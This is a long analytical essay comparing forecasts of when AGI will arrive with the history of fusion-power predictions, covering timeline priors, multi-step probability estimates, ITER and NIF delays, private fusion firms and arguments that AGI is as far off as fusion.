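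A commenter on a forum copy of the explainer *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the method useless because a "first trial" at building AGI has no clear meaning. Davidson has a good answer. The forecaster can start with a longer period, for example by supposing that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in the first 20 years, and work backwards. The results are then nearly the same whether a trial lasts a month or a year. Davidson has a weaker answer to Epoch AI's point that the choice of reference classes greatly affects the final figures. He admits that these choices are highly subjective and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

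The method also leaves out everything researchers know about how close they are to AGI. Davidson thought in 2021 that this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. The figures are probably too low now, because the method doesn't account for advances since 1956, including ChatGPT.

His most useful finding is that decades of failure are weak evidence against AGI. If the yearly chance started at 1 in 300, the 64 years without AGI lowered it only to 1 in 364. Someone who thought in 2021 that the chance of AGI by 2036 was far below 5% must have either expected from the start that AGI would take centuries or had evidence that the method leaves out.

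### When several advances are missing

Hassabis named three missing breakthroughs. Suppose that AGI needs three, that researchers are looking for each one separately, and that each search has lasted nine years. Under Lindy's law each has a 50% chance of success within nine more years, so if the searches are independent, the chance that all three succeed by then is ½ × ½ × ½, or 1/8. The median wait for all three is the value of t that satisfies

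(t/(9 + t))³ = 1/2

If a breakthrough needs three independent advances, each must have a probability of about 0.794, the cube root of one half, for the chance of getting all three to reach 50%. That takes about 35 years, compared with nine for a single advance. The chance of success within three years falls from 25% to about 1.6%.

The searches may not be independent. A machine that generalised as well as a person might need little else to learn continually, so one discovery could solve two of the three problems. If one discovery solved all three, the chance of success within nine years would be back at 50%. But researchers may be unable to start on the third problem until they have solved the first two, which would lengthen the wait.

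It also matters whether the forecaster knows how many advances remain. Davidson tested a version of his model in which AGI required several independent achievements, keeping the total chance of success in the first 100 years the same. The yearly chance started very low, since nobody could have achieved everything at once, but after 25 to 50 years it exceeded the chance in the simpler model. By 2020 some of the achievements might already have been in place. So the belief that AGI always needed several breakthroughs is only a weak reason for pessimism today. A forecaster who thinks three are still missing has a strong reason, but that judgment requires knowing what AGI needs.

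Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, extended this multiplication to ten steps that would all have to happen by 2043 for AI to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They gave a 60% chance to inventing the necessary algorithms, 40% to finding a way for AGIs to learn faster than people do, 16% to getting the running cost below $25 an hour, 60% to producing cheap and capable robots, and 46% to having enough chips and electricity. They put the chance of avoiding serious delay at 70% for regulation, 90% for AI itself, 70% for war, 90% for pandemics and 95% for economic depression. The product of all ten is 0.4%.

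They thought the missing discoveries were much more likely than that. The first two steps, which are about software, have a combined probability of 24%. The rest of the drop in probability comes from cost, manufacturing and politics, so their paper is mostly about whether AGI would be affordable and widely used by 2043.

Multiplying many probabilities together tends to produce a small number. Ten steps with an 80% chance each give 11%. The calculation is valid only if every step is necessary and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. One objection is that success at one step makes the others easier. If machines could learn any job faster than people, companies would have many new engineers to design robots, and investors would have much more reason to pay for chip factories. Another objection is that the list may leave out alternative routes. If a step has a 40% chance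 of success and an independent alternative has the same chance, the probability that at least one works is 64%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised both objections and thought they had avoided both mistakes. They kept the steps general, and they assumed that a world on the way to AGI would build factories much faster than we do today, but would also face more regulation and a higher risk of war. Even with more generous probabilities of 50% for the cost step, 90% for robots and 80% for chips, their estimate rises to only about 3%.

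But the cost step depends on a very uncertain estimate of the brain's computing speed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second, that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and that hardware would improve by no more than about a hundredfold in 15 years. Davidson used a colleague's median estimate of 10^15 operations per second for matching the brain's performance. If that estimate is right, the cost gap had already closed when Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote.

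### Whether more effort shortens the wait

Alexander thinks Lindy's law gives an upper bound on the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown faster than in any earlier field and AI may soon do research too. A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* similarly argues that if the number of people asking when AGI will come grows exponentially, most of them live near the end of the wait, and the median one is only one doubling time away from AGI.

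A forecaster could apply the bus-stop formula to work done instead of years passed. If the amount of research grows by 11% a year, researchers will need about four and a half years to do as much work as they did in the nine years after 2017. The median wait for an advance like the LLM then falls from nine years to about four and a half.

This assumes that a year of one person's work produces as much progress now as it did in 2017. But researchers may find the easiest ideas first. Davidson cites evidence that during the twentieth century, exponentially growing numbers of researchers produced a roughly constant rate of progress. If AI is similar, the number of researchers has to grow just to keep progress at the same pace. Alexander accepts this as the usual pattern but relies on the AI field growing unusually fast.

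A bigger problem for him is that the new researchers may not be looking for a new paradigm. He says himself that AI companies won't risk pursuing one while LLMs keep improving with scale. In that case, much of the extra effort goes into LLMs and does little to shorten the search for an alternative. He expects that if scaling stopped working, companies would spend a few months trying existing proposals and then resume their progress. That could happen if one of the proposals works, but promising proposals can fail, as capsule networks did.

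### From a new paradigm to AGI

A new paradigm would take some time to lead to AGI after its discovery, but Alexander expects the delay to be short. He says most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that companies now have the computers to do this.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a similar argument in an online debate in 2025. Another writer had called it extremely unlikely that a new paradigm could go from conception to a working AGI within seven years. Byrnes pointed out that in 2018 the best AI could not pass a school science test for 13-year-olds. He asked readers to imagine hearing a prediction that year that an approach almost nobody took seriously would be solving new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad within seven years. Most people would have called that absurd, but LLMs did it. He thought about 50% was a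 sensible starting point for the seven-year question.

The other writer answered that LLMs were still not AGI after seven years. Even among people who expected LLMs to reach AGI, most thought it would take another two to seven years, or 9 to 14 in total. If LLMs can never reach AGI, their history is evidence that a paradigm can improve very quickly, but not that one can reach AGI that quickly. Other ideas have developed far more slowly, as backpropagation did before AlexNet. LeCun has every reason to be hopeful about his own research plan, yet he said in 2024 that it would take at least a decade and probably much more.

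Byrnes replied that all this might justify uncertainty but not calling seven years extremely unlikely, and the other writer conceded that the phrase expressed an intuition. Byrnes was right about that, but his 50% also rests on little more than the observation that some things in AI take less than seven years and others take more.

The length of this delay greatly affects a forecast. With Alexander's figure of nine years since the LLM, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 10/19, or 53%, if one advance is missing and AGI follows it immediately. If AGI takes seven years to develop after that advance, the advance has to come by 2029, and the chance is 25%. If three independent advances are missing and development takes seven years after the last, the chance is 1/64, or less than 2%. Nobody knows how many advances are missing or how long development would take, so a forecaster can't choose among these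 figures from the waiting time alone.

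## Fusion power: what was promised and what happened

Fusion forecasters have an advantage over AGI forecasters because they know the numbers a reactor must reach. The British engineer John Lawson calculated them in 1955. Seventy-one years later, no fusion plant has sold any electricity, and most of the dates people announced in the meantime have passed.

### What a reactor has to do

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, which releases energy. The easiest reaction to start turns deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, into a helium nucleus and a neutron. Nuclei repel each other, so they have to collide very fast, which usually means heating the fuel to more than 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have broken up into nuclei and electrons. Many experiments hold the plasma with magnetic fields in a ring-shaped chamber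 called a tokamak. Others use lasers to crush a pellet of fuel so quickly that it fuses before it can fly apart.

The Lawson criterion is the combination of temperature, density and time at which a fusion plasma's self-heating exceeds all its heat losses. The neutrons produced by fusion escape, but the helium nuclei can stay in the plasma and heat the fuel. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, go through Lawson's reasoning and compare decades of experiments against the criterion.

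A simplified version takes only a few lines. Let n be the number of nuclei per cubic metre, half of them deuterium and half tritium. T is the temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV), each of which is about 11.6 million degrees. ⟨σv⟩ is the reactivity, which measures how readily nuclei fuse at that temperature, and E is the 3,500 keV of energy that each helium nucleus carries. Every cubic metre of plasma then heats itself at the rate

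(n/2) × (n/2) × ⟨σv⟩ × E

The same cubic metre contains 3nT of heat and loses it at the rate 3nT/τ. Here τ is the energy confinement time, which is longer when the plasma is better insulated. Self-heating keeps up with the losses if

n × T × τ ≥ 12T² / (⟨σv⟩ × E)

The left-hand side is the triple product. At 15 keV, or about 170 million degrees, the reactivity is roughly 2.7 × 10^(−22) cubic metres per second, so the triple product has to reach about 2.9 × 10^21 keV·s/m³. Researchers usually round this to 3 × 10^21. The threshold hardly changes between 10 and 20 keV. But Wurzel and Hsu show that below 4.3 keV a plasma radiates heat faster than the helium produced by fusion can replace it, no matter how well the plasma is insulated.

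If a tokamak holds 10^20 nuclei per cubic metre at 15 keV, about 1/250,000 as many particles as the same volume of air, it must confine them for 1.9 seconds. A laser that squeezed the fuel to 10^31 nuclei per cubic metre would need to hold it for only about 20 trillionths of a second.

The gain, Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy that the operators put into the fuel. Because helium carries a fifth of the fusion energy, a steady plasma that reaches a fraction x of the threshold has a gain of

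Q = 5x / (1 − x)

If the tokamak in the example had a confinement time of half a second, Q would be about 1.8. At one second it would be about 5.5, and at 1.9 seconds the plasma would need no outside heating. Real plasmas are hotter and denser at the centre than at the edge, so Q can't be calculated this simply from the triple product at the centre.

### Breakeven, net electricity and affordable electricity

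At Q = 1 a machine reaches scientific breakeven, meaning the fuel has released as much energy as it received. A power station needs a much higher Q. Suppose a plant puts 50 megawatts (MW) of heat into its plasma, using equipment that wastes half the electricity it draws, and its turbines turn 40% of all the heat into electricity. At Q = 4 the turbines would produce 100 MW, just enough to run the heating. At Q = 20 they would produce 420 MW, and the plant could sell 320 MW, less whatever its magnets and pumps used. Wurzel and Hsu think practical plants will probably need a Q of at least 20 with magnets and at least 100 with lasers, which waste more electricity.

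A plant that produces net electricity may still lose money. Neutrons damage the reactor's inner wall, and the plant earns nothing while workers replace it. Almost no tritium exists in nature, so a plant must also make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which no one has done on the scale required. Wurzel and Hsu call such considerations no less important than the Lawson criterion.

People who promise "fusion" by some date may mean any of these three things, and the dates could be decades apart.

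### Promises from 1955 to 1980

In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that someone would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. The Sun and the hydrogen bomb had shown that fusion could release energy, but Bhabha named no method for controlling it, so his prediction was a placeholder promise. Lawson's analysis was still secret.

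In January 1958 John Cockcroft, who ran Britain's atomic research centre at Harwell, said he was 90% certain that a machine called ZETA had produced neutrons from thermonuclear fusion. By May his researchers had found that the neutrons came from a few unusually fast particles, not from a plasma that was hot throughout.

A Soviet tokamak, T-3, did much better in 1968, and the next year a British team confirmed its temperatures with a laser thermometer. Governments then began to invest in tokamaks. In 1976 the American energy research agency, ERDA, published a plan with five schedules for a demonstration reactor, each tied to a level of spending.

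| Level of spending | Demonstration reactor running by |
|---|---|
| Maximum effective effort | 1990 |
| Accelerated | 1993 |
| Aggressive | 1998 |
| Moderate | 2005 |
| Unchanged from about 1978 | Never |

This forecast was much better than Bhabha's because it specified the machines researchers would build and their cost. In 1980 Congress passed a law setting a goal of a demonstration plant around the turn of the century, but never provided the money.

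Researchers nevertheless made rapid progress in the laboratory. Wurzel and Hsu's plot of record triple products shows that tokamaks improved more than ten-thousandfold between T-3 and the mid-1990s, doubling the record about every two years. In 1996 Japan's JT-60U reached a triple product of about 1.5 × 10^21 at the centre of its plasma, half the threshold. It used deuterium alone, but its operators later estimated that a similar plasma with tritium would have slightly exceeded breakeven. In 1997 the Joint European Torus (JET) in England used tritium and produced 16 MW of fusion power from 24 MW of heating, a Q of about 0.67.

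Anyone extending the trend in the triple product in 1996 would have expected the last doubling by about 1998. Thirty years later, tokamaks have made little further progress on this measure. The trend had depended on a series of larger and better machines, and in 1996 governments had not yet agreed to build the next one.

### The National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California fires 192 laser beams at a small metal cylinder with a fuel capsule inside. Its main purpose is to help the United States maintain its nuclear weapons without testing them. Its managers aimed to achieve ignition, the point at which fusion releases more energy than the lasers deliver, by the end of September 2012. Their computer simulations had indicated that this would work, but when the deadline passed, the capsules were producing far less energy than predicted.

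NIF succeeded ten years later, on 5 December 2022, when it released 3.15 megajoules (MJ) of fusion energy from 2.05 MJ of laser energy, a Q of 1.54. In April 2025 it released 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ, a Q of about 4.1. As of August 2026, NIF was still the only machine to have exceeded Q = 1, according to *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026).

NIF's lasers drew about 300 MJ from the grid for the 2022 shot, so the fusion energy was about 1% of the electricity used. Newer lasers would waste less, but a power plant would have to fire several times a second, and NIF's operators wait hours between shots. Pacific Fusion, a company that broke ground on its own machine in August 2026, says nobody has produced more fusion energy than a machine initially stored. It hopes to do so by 2030.

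### ITER

ITER is a very large tokamak that 35 nations are building in southern France. It is designed to produce 500 MW of fusion power from 50 MW of heating (a Q of 10) for 400 seconds at a time. It will generate no electricity. World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reports that ITER may need another 300 MW of electricity to run. Turbines that converted 40% of its heat to electricity would produce about 220 MW, less than the additional 300 MW alone.

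Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* lists the successive dates for ITER's first plasma. In 2011 managers postponed it from 2016 to 2019, and a year later to 2020. In 2016 they postponed it to 2025. In 2024 they dropped the early test and planned to start research in 2034.

These dates can be compared using slippage, the number of years a predicted date moves later per calendar year:

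slippage = (new date − old date) / (years between the two forecasts)

Slippage is the number of years a project's expected date is pushed back for each year that passes. A project on schedule has a slippage of 0, and if slippage stays at 1, the time remaining never shrinks. In 2011 ITER was scheduled to start in eight years, and in 2024 it was scheduled to start in ten. Its start date had moved by 15 years in 13, a slippage of about 1.15.

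ITER's managers reasonably reply that the 2025 test would have been brief, using plain hydrogen and less than 1% of the full plasma current, because important parts would still have been missing. Director-general Pietro Barabaschi called it "rather symbolic". The machine that starts in 2034 should be much more complete. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) compares the old and new plans, and the length of the delay depends on which milestone is compared.

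| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025 | 2034 | 1.1 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 | 0.4 |
| Fusion with deuterium alone | About 2035 | 2035 | About 0 |
| Fusion with deuterium and tritium | 2035 | 2039 | 0.5 |

The last row matters most for power. A four-year delay over eight years is bad, but much better than the headlines about a lost decade suggested. Construction has since gone well. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that workers had installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor's core almost six months early. The last large component reached the site in October.

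### SPARC and Helion

Private companies have promised to be faster. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), founded in 2018, is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. SPARC is much smaller than ITER because its newer superconductors can carry the current for stronger magnets. If the plasma's pressure rises in proportion to the magnetic pressure, fusion power per cubic metre grows as the fourth power of the magnetic field. ITER's field will be 5.3 tesla in the plasma and SPARC's can reach 12.2, so SPARC could produce about 28 times as much power per cubic metre.

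In 2021 CFS expected to finish SPARC in 2025. According to Khaleej Times' *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan’s Fujikura* (2026), the company now plans to switch it on in 2027. The target date therefore slipped by two years between 2021 and 2026, or 0.4 years per year. CFS expects its first power plant, in Virginia, to join the grid in the early 2030s.

Shankland, who works for CFS, writes that CFS designed SPARC for a Q above 10, so reaching 1 should be fairly easy. He quotes the company's chief scientist, who says expert reviewers doubted only the magnets. CFS successfully tested a large prototype magnet in 2021 and has since tested 13 of the production magnets. The company has an interest in sounding confident, but it has named the main obstacle, shown outsiders how it dealt with that obstacle, and set a target that everyone will be able to check.

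Helion, a company in Washington state, is harder to assess. It fires two rings of plasma at each other, squeezes them with magnets and aims to recover electricity as the plasma expands, without a steam turbine. In 2021 it said its prototype, Polaris, would demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024. In February 2026, POWER's *Helion Announces Fusion Milestone, Moves Closer to Commercial Deployment* reported that Polaris had fused deuterium and tritium and reached 150 million degrees. That is hot enough, but temperature is only one of the three factors in the triple product.

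Net electricity has not followed, and Helion has changed its goal for Polaris. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, found that the company now describes the goal as "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which requires only that some fusion energy become electricity. Helion explained that the industry had not defined net electricity well. It also removed from its website a prediction that its first power plant, Orion, would begin producing electricity by 2028. The site now refers to "initial operations" that year, and an executive has said that Orion will not reach its full 50 MW in 2028. Nobody can calculate how far the original Polaris target has slipped, because Helion has not announced a new date for it.

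Two papers published in 2026 question Helion's physics. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably wouldn't release enough fusion energy to cover its losses. Karl Lackner examined Helion's assumption that the nuclei can stay much hotter than the electrons around them, and concluded that it probably wouldn't hold in a power plant. Helion replies that it can recover energy before the nuclei cool, and more efficiently than older estimates suggest. A published measurement of net electricity would do a lot to settle the argument, but Neuhauser notes that Helion generally shares much less of its research than its competitors.

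Wurzel and Hsu point out that most private fusion companies, like Helion, have chosen designs with poorer results so far than tokamaks or lasers, because they expect the eventual plants to be cheaper or easier for the public to accept.

### How far away fusion has seemed

Fusion researchers have heard for decades the joke that fusion is always 30 years away. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tested it by searching three academic databases for statements about when fusion would arrive. They found 45 documents from 1986 to 2022, including journal articles, government reports and magazine pieces. They separated statements about a first demonstration plant from those about commercial power and fitted curves to each group.

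On the paper's fitted curve, a demonstration fusion plant was 28.3 years away in 2002 and 17.8 years away in 2022. These figures are not averages of the predictions made in those years. The date implied by the curve therefore moved from about 2030 to about 2040.

| Year | Expected wait | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 |
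| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 |

The expected wait for fusion power fell by 10.5 years between 2002 and 2022, so the joke that it never gets closer is wrong for that period. But 20 years had passed, so the expected date moved 9.5 years later, from about 2030.3 to 2039.8. It slipped by almost half a year per year (0.475) on average, and all of that delay came in the first decade.

If the predicted date slips by s years every year, a wait of W years becomes W/(1 − s) years. At the average slippage of 0.475, the 17.8-year wait would become about 34 years, and the first plant would arrive around 2056. If the date stayed fixed, as it did after 2012, the plant would arrive around 2040.

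We can't tell from the data which is more likely. Takeda and colleagues admit that their search was not systematic and that the statements often reflect opinion more than technical assessment. Only one of their statements about a demonstration plant dates from before 2000, so the figure for 1992 is close to a guess. They also counted jokes and quotations as sincere expectations. They recorded a 2021 article's remark that a working reactor is "always just 30 years away" as 30 years. A 2022 article said that most companies didn't expect to power any grid until the 2030s at the earliest, and they recorded this minimum as a prediction of 8 years.

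The curve's shape is also a problem. It is a parabola that peaks in 2006, and if it continued, the wait would reach zero around 2031, yet its value for 2022 implies a date around 2040. In a straight line fitted to the same statements, the wait falls by 2.5 years per decade, so the predicted date slips by about 0.75 years each year, but that trend is weak enough that it could be due to chance.

Shutaro Takeda, the lead author, co-founded Kyoto Fusioneering, which develops equipment for fusion plants, so he has a commercial interest in optimism about fusion. That doesn't make the arithmetic wrong, and anyone can check the quotations because the paper prints them all. The data are not enough to support its conclusion that progress is accelerating. Expectations became more optimistic after about 2010, when private companies with ambitious schedules began to appear, and the sample includes those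 schedules.

### Why fusion was late

Fusion researchers often blame the lack of a reactor on too little funding, and the 1976 plan is their best evidence. The planners said that one level of spending would never produce a reactor. American spending on fusion fell after the early 1980s, and by the mid-1990s it was well below that level. The plan's forecast for spending this low has not been wrong so far.

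The full budget would not necessarily have produced a reactor in 1990, because the planners did not yet know how badly strong heating would affect a tokamak. In the early 1980s researchers found that the confinement time fell as they increased the heating power, so bigger heaters helped much less than they had hoped. In 1982 a German team came across a state called H-mode, in which the edge of the plasma insulates much better and the confinement time roughly doubles. ITER's design relies on H-mode. With more money, researchers would probably have discovered both the problem and the remedy sooner, but they might first have built an expensive demonstration reactor that didn't work.

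Unexpected instabilities that let plasma escape explain much of the delay before the 1990s. Each time researchers suppressed one, another appeared in hotter and denser plasmas. The Lawson criterion did not predict these instabilities because Lawson calculated how well the plasma had to be insulated without considering how anyone would confine it.

Simulation errors mattered most at the National Ignition Facility (NIF). Its researchers had a detailed theory and some of the world's most powerful computers, but small imperfections in the capsules and uneven compression degraded the shots more than the models predicted. They succeeded after years of experiments with better capsules, more laser energy and design changes. The simulations helped researchers interpret those experiments, but they had been a poor basis for setting a deadline.

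Slow and costly experiments are the main reason for the delays since the 1990s. A programmer can fix a mistake in an afternoon, whereas Europe took 16 years to make its five sections of ITER's vacuum vessel, each 440 tonnes of steel built to within a few millimetres. When inspectors found cracks in ITER's cooling pipes, repairs delayed the whole machine. The pandemic closed some of ITER's suppliers' factories, but ITER also admits to quality problems and over-optimistic planning. A presentation by Becoulet lists "unrealistic plans" among the causes. Projects with quick experiments can also run late. Helion has built seven prototypes and still missed its date.

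Governments kept paying for ITER as its estimated cost rose from €5 billion in 2001 to about €15 billion in 2010, yet the start date kept getting later, so a lack of money can't fully explain the delays. But a shortage of money did shape the project early on. The United States left in 1998 because of the €10 billion price, and the remaining partners spent the next three years designing a cheaper machine.

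Weak demand explains much of the funding problem. American spending on fusion rose after the oil crisis of 1973, when energy looked scarce, and fell once oil became cheap again in the 1980s. Governments could also get electricity from coal, gas and ordinary nuclear reactors. Politicians had little reason to pay for a fusion plant that might not work if even a working one would have saved little money.

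Demand is stronger now. CFS has raised $4 billion, and Microsoft has agreed to buy electricity from Helion's first plant. If money was the main obstacle, well-funded companies should start to meet their dates. But investors can also encourage unrealistic dates, as Neuhauser suggests when he writes that bold claims helped Helion raise $1.5 billion.

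## What the fusion comparison shows about AI

Sceptics about AGI use fusion to make two arguments that are easy to confuse. One is that AGI resembles fusion because its expected date keeps getting later. The other is that fusion is late even though physicists know what a reactor must do, so AGI, which has no comparable theory, must be later still. Only the first argument depends on the record of old forecasts. The second would apply even to a technology whose arrival nobody had tried to predict.

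### A date that keeps receding

World of Weird Things' *how do you build the everything machine?* (2025) repeats the joke that fusion is always 20 years away and adds that you can say the same about AGI. Fusion's history can't establish that about AGI. Someone would have to collect old AGI forecasts and measure how much they slipped, as Takeda and colleagues did for fusion.

A predicted wait that never got shorter would also prove less than the joke suggests. An atom of promethium-145, a radioactive metal, lasts about 25 years on average, and if it is still there after ten years, its expected remaining life is still 25 years. A physicist could correctly repeat that estimate every year until the atom decayed, even though the atom always has an even chance of decaying within about 18 years. Someone who always says that AGI is 20 years away could be right in the same way, if each year brings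 the same chance of finding a missing idea. ITER's managers can't use this defence, because the time needed to finish a building should fall as construction proceeds.

### Known physics and still late

*AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion* (Zoellner, 2021), posted on the online forum LessWrong a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, concluded that AGI was no closer than commercial fusion and probably much further away. Zoellner described the two technologies, labelled only A and B, and asked readers which they would expect first. In Zoellner's description, scientists fully understand the physical laws behind fusion, agree that an available blueprint will work, and have tens of billions of dollars to build it. For AGI, nobody agrees on the rules that decide whether a system will work, and the general view is that existing blueprints will fail however much anyone scales them up. The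 largest AGI projects cost only tens of millions of dollars, and people often call even that too expensive.

He also gave fusion less than an even chance of achieving "positive energy" by 2035, then ITER's target date. Thirteen months later NIF got more energy out of its fuel than its lasers had put in. If he meant ITER, though, he will probably be right, because its managers now plan to start using deuterium and tritium in 2039.

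Zoellner's claim about laws has held up best. Replying to readers, he said that AGI has no equivalent of E = mc² or the Standard Model, physicists' theory of fundamental particles. That is still true in late 2026, although researchers have begun to derive some of the scaling laws. Physical laws let fusion researchers rule out many unworkable approaches, as one reader pointed out, but AI researchers have no such test for a new design.

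But the comparison mixes up knowledge of a system's parts with knowledge of how the whole system behaves. Physicists understand the chips that run a neural network about as well as they understand colliding nuclei. Nobody can calculate in advance everything a very large network will learn, but for decades fusion researchers couldn't calculate what a hot plasma would do either. They came across H-mode by experiment. Fusion's real advantage is the Lawson criterion, which lets researchers measure how far they still have to go.

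The claim about blueprints was weaker from the start. A reader objected that there was no consensus that tokamaks would provide practically useful energy. Zoellner replied that about 99% of people who had studied fusion would think a tokamak could exceed Q = 1 with current technology. Both may have been right, since Q = 1 is far short of commercially viable electricity. But Zoellner's conclusion was about commercial fusion, which had no agreed blueprint in 2021 and still has none.

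The same reader accused him of grossly misrepresenting what AI researchers thought. The AAAI's survey of early 2025 suggests that most of them doubted that scaling would be enough. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six problems that scaling will not solve: hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones), continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. It also claims that LLMs have made no progress on any of them. This claim is hard to believe for reliability, at least in mathematics, where recent models do far better than GPT-3.

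*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* makes a better case by focusing on video. Models can't learn from video nearly as well as they learn from text, and more computing or data won't help because a shortage of either isn't the cause. A forecaster who assumes that someone will solve this in time might as well assume that someone will solve AGI by any date she likes. That is a fair criticism of placeholder promises, but it doesn't support Zoellner's premise, because companies were free to change the blueprint and, as Demski noted, have since done so twice. Even a real consensus against the methods of 2021 couldn't have shown when better ones would arrive.

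### AI spending in 2026

Zoellner's claim about money is now out of date. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, most of which goes on data centres and their chips. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. At the third-quarter rate of about $2.3 billion a day, they would spend the equivalent of ITER's cost as estimated in 2010, roughly $20 billion, in nine days.

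These figures exaggerate the effort to build AGI, because data centres also run ordinary websites and today's chatbots. But if only 1% of the money went towards AGI, that would still be about $7 billion a year, compared with the tens of millions that Zoellner gave for the largest projects. He was also comparing unlike things in 2021, as a reader told him at the time. ITER's cost covers decades of construction, so he should have compared it with everything that AI researchers spent on hardware over a similar period, not with the cost of training one model.

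The same reader thought Zoellner had shown only that politicians funded fusion more readily, which isn't evidence about the technology. The same objection can be made to citing current AI spending as a sign that AGI is near. Investors can be as wrong as politicians, and money for bigger data centres doesn't necessarily fund the search for a missing idea.

### Whether the better-understood technology arrives first

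Even if all of Zoellner's premises had been true, his conclusion would follow only if better-understood technologies usually arrive first. A simple way to test this is to divide the wait for a technology into two parts:

total wait = time to find the missing ideas + time to build

A good theory shortens the search for a workable method, but building the technology can still take decades. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fusion needs 20 years of construction and no new ideas, while AGI needs ten years of searching and five of building. AGI would then come first, even though people understood it less well. If the search took 40 years instead, fusion would come first.

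Fusion is also an unrepresentative example of a well-understood technology. It comes to mind partly because it is late, and the technologies people are still waiting for after physicists have worked out the principles tend to be hard to build. People stopped waiting for a fission reactor because Fermi had one running four years after Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission.

History offers examples on both sides. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for the speed a rocket can reach:

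v = u × ln(m₀/m₁)

Here u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's mass at the start and m₁ is its mass after burning its fuel. A satellite in a low orbit moves at about 8 kilometres per second. If the exhaust leaves at 3 kilometres per second, the rocket must start out about 14 times as heavy as it ends, and heavier still to overcome gravity and air resistance. Engineers had this numerical condition for spaceflight in the year the Wright brothers flew without an adequate theory of lift, but the first satellite was not launched until 1957.

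The race to the Moon supports Zoellner's view instead. In 1961 President Kennedy promised a landing by the end of the decade. The physics was already accepted, and astronauts landed in 1969. In 1971 President Nixon signed a law to speed up cancer research, and some of its supporters hoped for a cure by 1976. Biologists understood cancer much less well than engineers understood rockets, and many cancers still have no cure. Such pairs are easy to pick with hindsight, so they show that the better-understood technology sometimes loses, but not how often it wins.

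One of Zoellner's readers made a similar point using the Breitspurbahn, a railway with tracks three metres apart that Hitler wanted to build between European cities. It needed no dramatic new technology, but nobody built it, and meanwhile people landed on the Moon and started carrying smartphones. The reader concluded that surprising technologies regularly upset all plans. The railway is a weak example because the project ended when Hitler's government fell. It mainly shows that people can know how to build something and still have no reason to build it.

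Another reader thought that AI experts had often underestimated the pace of progress, whereas fusion experts had overestimated it. Zoellner replied that people had been too optimistic about thinking machines at least since Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century. The reader was including narrow AI, while Zoellner meant AGI. Both could be right, because experts can easily be too pessimistic about the next task while being too optimistic about the final goal.

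A more interesting reply was that only controlled fusion has proved hard. The United States exploded its first hydrogen bomb in 1952. The reader thought AGI would be more like the bomb than the reactor, because it would sustain itself once built. That might be true of a machine that only has to exist. But selling AGI is more like running a reactor, because the AGI has to do what customers ask, reliably and at a price they will pay.

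The same reader also offered an argument for the other side. Stars have been producing fusion for most of the history of the universe, but nobody has seen intelligence anywhere except on Earth, which might suggest that intelligence is harder to produce. However, the way stars produce fusion may be useless to an engineer. The Sun's own weight holds its plasma together, and its core produces less heat per cubic metre than a human body does, which is too little for a practical power station.

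### What makes research fast or slow

It is more useful to ask which of the things that slowed fusion also apply to AI. The most important is the time it takes to learn from an experiment. Ellis, in *AI/ML in Fusion Energy*, counts more than 150 tokamaks built worldwide, but only a few were large enough to come near breakeven. One was JET, where researchers worked for 40 years, until 2023 (Griffin, Wallace and Brown, 2026, *Science Needs AI Data Stocktakes*). They could run JET many times a day, but to learn how a much bigger plasma behaved, they needed governments to agree on and build a new machine.

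AI researchers can try an idea on a small model within days, and a company can train a large one in months. Suppose a fusion team needs eight years per machine and an AI team needs six months per model. In 24 years, the fusion team would learn from three machines and the AI team from 48 models.

Experiments in fusion and AI differ less in cost than one might expect. Heninger, who worked in fusion before he turned to AI policy, wrote in *Racing Towards Fusion and AI* (2025) that he thought making something impressive took on the order of $1 billion in either field. AI may also be losing some of its advantage in speed, because the largest models need new data centres. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late. *A virtuous circle*, in The Chemical Engineer, describes fusion companies trying to replace some physical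 prototypes with computer simulations, though simulations misled NIF's managers.

A half-successful AI is also much easier to sell than a half-successful reactor. AI companies have paying customers for systems that fall well short of AGI, but a reactor that uses more electricity than it makes has none to sell. Kleinman Center's *Paying for Nuclear Fusion* describes fusion as close to a $10 billion industry that generates no electricity, so its money comes from investors who hope it eventually will. CFS does supply its superconducting tape to other fusion companies, but that is a small business compared with selling power.

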